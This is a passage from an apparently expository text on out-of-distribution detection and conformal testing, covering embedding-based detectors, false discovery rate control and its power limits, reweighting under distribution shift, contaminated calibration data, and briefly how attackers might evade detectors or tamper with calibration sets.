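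Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain collections, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and rocks. On six of the eight, the 2,048-dimensional embeddings effectively varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. These are average AUROCs for two kinds of OOD image:

| Detector | Unseen classes from the same collection | Other kinds of image |
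| --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Energy | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| Nearest neighbors | 72.2% | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.4% | 91.2% |
| ViM | 73.7% | 90.8% |
| Mahalanobis on unmodified DINOv2 embeddings | 62.3% | 99.6% |

Distance-based scores beat softmax by 6 to 10 points on other kinds of images but had essentially no advantage on unseen classes. Mahalanobis and ViM, which give extra weight to directions with little ID variation, also beat nearest neighbors. In 38 of 40 data splits, OOD embeddings extended further outside the main directions than ID embeddings, so training had usually weakened the signal but not erased it.

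The DINOv2 row shows how much features learned from varied images can improve a detector. But DINOv2 had never learned to distinguish one tissue from another, so it did worse on unseen classes. With a threshold that caught 95% of OOD images, it wrongly flagged 1.1% of familiar images when the OOD images were other kinds of image and 81.2% when they were unseen classes.

Supervised contrastive training pulls the embeddings of same-class images together, but it lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 91.2% to 85.9% on other kinds of image and from 72.4% to 60.2% on unseen classes. A tighter covering set doesn't help if the OOD embeddings contract along with the ID ones.

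Yang and colleagues trained the network to predict both the class and the part of the DINOv2 embedding that doesn't separate the classes. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 95.6% and 77.6%, and the deployed system doesn't need to run DINOv2. Networks that started from DINOv2 gained less. Detecting unseen classes remained hard with every method.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

When outliers are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. A developer who screens inputs in batches can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the average share of alarms that are false, counting a batch with no alarms as zero. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995. For a batch of m inputs and a level α, it works like this:

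1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

About mt of m ID inputs have a p-value of at most t by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the threshold t = αk/m, where k is the number of alarms, so about αk ID inputs raise false alarms, which is a share α of all alarms. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set aren't independent, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate.

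*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that this control can leave almost no power. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and a level of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.000999. The threshold for k alarms is 0.1k/1,000, which is 0.0009 for nine alarms and 0.001 for ten. The procedure therefore has to flag at least ten inputs or none.

Suppose the batch contains ten outliers and all of them score above every ID input. They all have p-values of 1/1,001, so the procedure always finds them. With only five such outliers, at least five ID inputs from the batch must also score above all 1,000 calibration inputs. The batch has 995 ID inputs, so this happens when the five highest of all 1,995 ID scores belong to the batch, which has probability

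(995/1,995) × (994/1,994) × (993/1,993) × (992/1,992) × (991/1,991) ≈ 3.1%.

The procedure finds all five outliers about 3% of the time and none otherwise, so its power is 0.031. Cases with more alarms add almost nothing to that figure. A better score can't help, because the outliers already have the highest scores.

More calibration data can. If a batch of m inputs contains m₁ perfectly separated outliers, the procedure is certain to find them when

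n + 1 ≥ m/(αm₁).

Five outliers in 1,000 require 1,999 calibration inputs, and a single outlier requires 9,999. Below the required number, adding calibration inputs can slightly reduce power. With five outliers, going from 1,000 to 1,100 calibration inputs lowers power from 3.1% to 2.4%, because the procedure still needs ten alarms, the outliers can supply only five, and ID inputs are less likely to supply the rest.

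### Equal AUROC, unequal power

With imperfect scores, power depends on how many outliers score above nearly all in-distribution inputs. AUROC depends on the whole range of scores, so it can be a poor guide to power.

Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors, each with an AUROC of 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 inputs containing 50 outliers, and a 10% level, one detector had a power of 0.02% and the other 49.5%. If a share t of ID inputs score at or above a given threshold, the share of outliers that do so is 1 − (1 − t)⁹ for the low-power detector and t^(1/9) for the high-power one. At t = 0.5%, these shares are 4.4% and 55.5%.

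At any threshold, the weak detector is at most nine times as likely to flag an outlier as an ID input. A threshold of t flags 950t ID inputs on average and at most 450t outliers, so at least about 68% of the expected alarms are false, whatever the threshold. The strong detector can use a threshold of about 0.29%, which flags roughly 26 outliers and three ID inputs. A third detector had an AUROC of only 80% but placed more outliers at the top of its ranking. Its power was 9.6%, also higher than the weak detector's.

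The same pattern appeared in tests of three detectors on eight tabular datasets, with 2,000 calibration inputs and five outliers in each batch of 100. Across the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, power correlated more strongly with the share of outliers scoring above 99.5% of ID inputs (rank correlation 0.92) than with AUROC (0.43). Isolation forest had an AUROC of 97.0% but a power of only 4.2% on one dataset, while a histogram-based detector had a lower AUROC (86.7%) but a higher power (33.5%) on another.

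FPR95 isn't enough to judge a detector for rare outliers either, because it measures the miss rate of a region that leaves out 5% of ID inputs, ten times as many as in this test. A developer should instead measure the miss rate of a region that covers at least 99.5% of ID inputs.

An outlier's chance of being detected also depends on the other inputs in the batch. In a simulation with an AUROC of 99%, the only outlier in a batch of 25 had a 74.5% chance of being detected. Adding ID inputs to bring the batch to 250 lowered that chance to 44.7%, although the outlier's p-value stayed the same. Replacing nine of the ID inputs with outliers raised it to 69.9%.

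The false discovery rate is also only an average over calibration sets. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's real-data tests, the average share of alarms that were false exceeded the 10% target for a median of 37% of calibration sets. Correcting the p-values to meet the target for most calibration sets reduced median power from 10.3% to 0.7%.

A developer who raises the level after seeing too few alarms also loses the ordinary guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper limit on the actual share of false alarms. The limit is found by simulating the joint distribution of ID p-values, and it holds at every threshold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer can therefore look at the results before choosing a threshold.

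### When familiar inputs change

A harmless change in in-distribution inputs can break exchangeability. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs were taken by day and 10% at night, and a detector flags 4% of familiar objects by day and 14% at night. Its false alarm rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. If half of the photographs in deployment are taken at night, the rate rises to 9%, even though no new kind of object has appeared. Collecting more calibration data in the old proportions doesn't help.

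As in the full-spectrum test, whether a detector should ignore a change depends on what the detector is for. Some changes damage an image so much that it can't be classified, even though its class is familiar. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should flag such damage, but describes a continuum between it and benign corruption, with no agreed boundary.

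If the change is one the detector should ignore, a developer can reweight the calibration inputs. The weight w(x) is the density of ID inputs at x in deployment divided by their density at x in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is

p(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs].

In the example, each day photograph has a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each night photograph a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The two groups then contribute equally, as they do in deployment, and a 5% test again flags at most 5% of ID inputs.

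The weighting repairs the overall rate but costs resolution. With 900 day and 100 night photographs, the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ² = 1,000²/2,778 = 360.

The smallest possible p-value for a night photograph is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, instead of 0.1%. In a batch of 1,000 at a 10% level, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could flag a night photograph only if it also flagged at least 49 others in the batch.

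Separate calibration sets for day and night would also work here, though the smallest night p-value would be 1/101, or about 1%. Weighting is more useful when the inputs change gradually or don't fall into obvious groups.

Neither method can make up for missing data. If the calibration set contains no night photographs, there are none to give more weight to. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore limit the method to shifts in which the old and new distributions overlap. Photographs and drawings may overlap too little for reweighting to help.

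The weights also have to be accurate. A developer can estimate them by training a classifier to separate calibration inputs from recent traffic, but the traffic may contain outliers. If it does, calibration inputs that resemble those outliers get too much weight, which raises the outliers' p-values and makes them harder to detect.

### What reweighting costs

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the loss of power from reweighting on their eight tabular datasets. Under a mild shift with 2,000 calibration inputs, median power was 9.9% without weights, 8.1% with the correct weights and 5.2% with estimated weights. The unweighted test has no guarantee under such a shift, but it clearly exceeded its 10% false discovery level in only five of 360 configurations. Reweighting was much easier to justify under a stronger shift, where the old and new distributions shared about 44% of their probability and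 the unweighted test's median false discovery rate reached about 25%.

In simulations, calibrating on data from the new distribution gave more power than reweighting the old data. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 50% overlap, power was 55.9% with new data and 23.2% with reweighting. With 5,000 inputs, it was 61.0% and 45.4%. In another simulation, the shift didn't affect the scores, so the unweighted test would have been valid, but reweighting left a power of only 16.8%. A developer should therefore check whether a change affects the ID scores before correcting for it.

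Some of this loss comes from the method for choosing alarms. Weighted p-values can depend on one another in ways that the usual proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't cover. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead used weighted conformalized selection, which guarantees control of the false discovery rate when the weights are correct. But it includes a random step that can discard every alarm in the batch, and in these two simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs, it found no outliers in about half of the runs.

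Lim (2026) proves in *Almost Controlled* that the ordinary procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate when the p-values are weighted. One constructed example, with 80 calibration inputs, eight test inputs and a 10% target, has a false discovery rate of 11.4%. Its weights are extreme, with the largest 137 times the smallest.

Let B be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest and q the chosen level. In every case Lim's searches found in a simplified model, the relative excess stayed below 0.17√(Bm/(nq)) as long as B was at most a tenth of n. In the day-and-night example, B is 9, so by this rule of thumb the false discovery rate for a batch of ten inputs could be up to about 11.6% instead of 10%. The possible excess grows with batch size. Lim also gives a lower level at which the procedure is guaranteed to keep the false discovery rate at or below the target, but it is much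 more conservative.

### Tests that use context

An input may be strange only in its context. Five hundred bicycle rentals in an hour may be normal at 8 a.m. but very odd at 3 a.m. A localized test therefore gives more weight to calibration examples from similar contexts, here similar times of day. This is like calibrating each group separately, but without sharp boundaries between groups, and it has the same drawback: there are fewer examples to compare with.

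*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost information from the test batch. The method uses both calibration and test inputs to estimate how high each score is for its context, giving less weight to test inputs that look unlike the calibration data. It then ranks the new input's estimate among those of the calibration inputs. The p-value remains valid because the estimation treats the new input and the calibration inputs alike. But the guarantee for the false discovery rate assumes that the mix of contexts hasn't changed, so it wouldn't apply if a city's share of night-time rentals had grown.

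Context can also show where outliers are likely. Attacks on a computer network may cluster at certain hours, for example, so a test could gain power by lowering its standard of evidence at those times. Doing this naively breaks exchangeability, because the test treats some inputs differently from the calibration data. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, avoid the problem by pairing inputs:

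1. Pair each test input with a held-out ID input, called its mirror.
2. Compute a p-value for both and divide both by the same weight, which is larger where outliers seem more common.
3. Call a pair a win for the test input if its result is smaller, and a win for the mirror otherwise.
4. At each threshold, estimate the share of false alarms as (1 + wins for mirrors)/(wins for test inputs), counting only wins whose result is below the threshold.
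5. Flag the test inputs that win below the loosest threshold at which this estimate is at most α.

An ID test input and its mirror are equally likely to win, so the number of mirror wins indicates how many of the test inputs' wins are due to chance. If test inputs win 40 times and mirrors win three times, the estimated share of test-input wins due to chance is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%.

The method needs a calibration set and as many mirrors as test inputs. It also can't flag fewer than ten inputs at a 10% level, because the estimate is at least one divided by the number of flagged inputs. It is therefore unsuitable for a batch with only one or two outliers, even with side information and any amount of calibration data.

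Time series raise a similar problem, since recent measurements may be a better guide than old ones. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, weight past forecasting errors by how useful they are for judging the current one. Let W be the sum of the weights wᵢ, each between 0 and 1, and let dᵢ measure how much the distribution of the whole sequence of errors changes when the new error swaps places with error i. The false alarm rate is then at most

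α + Σ wᵢdᵢ/(W + 1).

Suppose there are 100 recent errors with dᵢ = 0 and 100 old ones with dᵢ = 0.2. If all have a weight of 1, the bound is about 10 percentage points above the target. Dropping the old errors removes the excess but raises the smallest usable alarm level, 1/(W + 1), from 0.5% to 1%. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights by making past p-values as close to uniform as possible while keeping W large enough for the alarm level the user needs. With any test that adapts in this way, a long-lasting fault may gradually become part of the normal record.

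### Outliers in the calibration data

Unnoticed outliers in the calibration set usually move the boundary outward. In the earlier example with 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the boundary is the 950th-lowest score. Suppose 30 of the 999 inputs are outliers and score above all the others. The boundary is then the 950th-lowest score among the 969 ID inputs, so the false alarm rate is 20/970, or 2.1%. With 50 such outliers, the boundary is the lowest outlier score. The test then almost never flags an ID input, but it misses every outlier that scores at or below the boundary.

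Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the general rule. With n₀ ID inputs and n₁ outliers in the calibration set,

false alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of those outliers that score at or below the boundary. The false alarm rate falls below the target if F is less than 1 − α, which is true of any reasonably good detector. If the outliers have *low* scores, the boundary moves inward instead, but much less. With 30 outliers that score below every ID input, F is 1 and the limit rises only from 5% to 5.15%.

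Bashari and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbor detector with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a target false alarm rate of 1%. They put the same share of outliers in the training and calibration sets. The results are averages over six OOD collections, and power is given relative to the power obtained with the contaminated calibration set.

| Calibration data | False alarms, 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated | Relative power, 5% contaminated |
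| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contaminated | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Outliers removed after checking the 50 highest scores | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |

At 5% contamination, a clean calibration set would have nearly doubled the power. Deleting the highest scores also increases power, but it removes unusual ID inputs along with the outliers. This moves the boundary too far inward and produces more than three times the intended false alarms. Having a person check the 50 highest scores and delete only the real outliers recovered most of the power without the excess false alarms. Calibrating only on the ID inputs among 50 chosen at random gave no power, because the smallest possible p-value was then above 1%.

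### Inputs chosen to get past the detector

A 95% coverage guarantee applies to random draws from the ID distribution. It does not limit how many other inputs fall inside the region, and an attacker can search for one that does.

If a detector misses 0.1% of ordinary outliers, someone who can try 1,000 independently drawn variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Someone who can see the score, or learn about it from repeated attempts, can do better by keeping the changes that lower it. Only the input's embedding has to enter the accepted region, and very different inputs can share an embedding, so the input itself can remain unlike the familiar data. A smaller region makes accidental misses less likely, but it still contains embeddings that an attacker can aim for.

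*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors scored CIFAR-10 images altered to mislead a classifier as closer to familiar images than butterflies or handwritten digits. This is weak evidence about whether altered images can evade an OOD detector, because the images started as CIFAR-10 photographs and the alterations weren't designed to mislead a detector. Altering images to change the detector's own score would be a harder test.

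An attacker with access to the calibration data could also tamper with it to evade the detector. Bashari and colleagues' reassuring result about contamination concerns false alarms, but the outward movement of the boundary that limits false alarms also helps an attacker. In the example with 999 calibration inputs, planting 50 with extreme scores would be enough to let through every later input that scored no higher than the planted ones.
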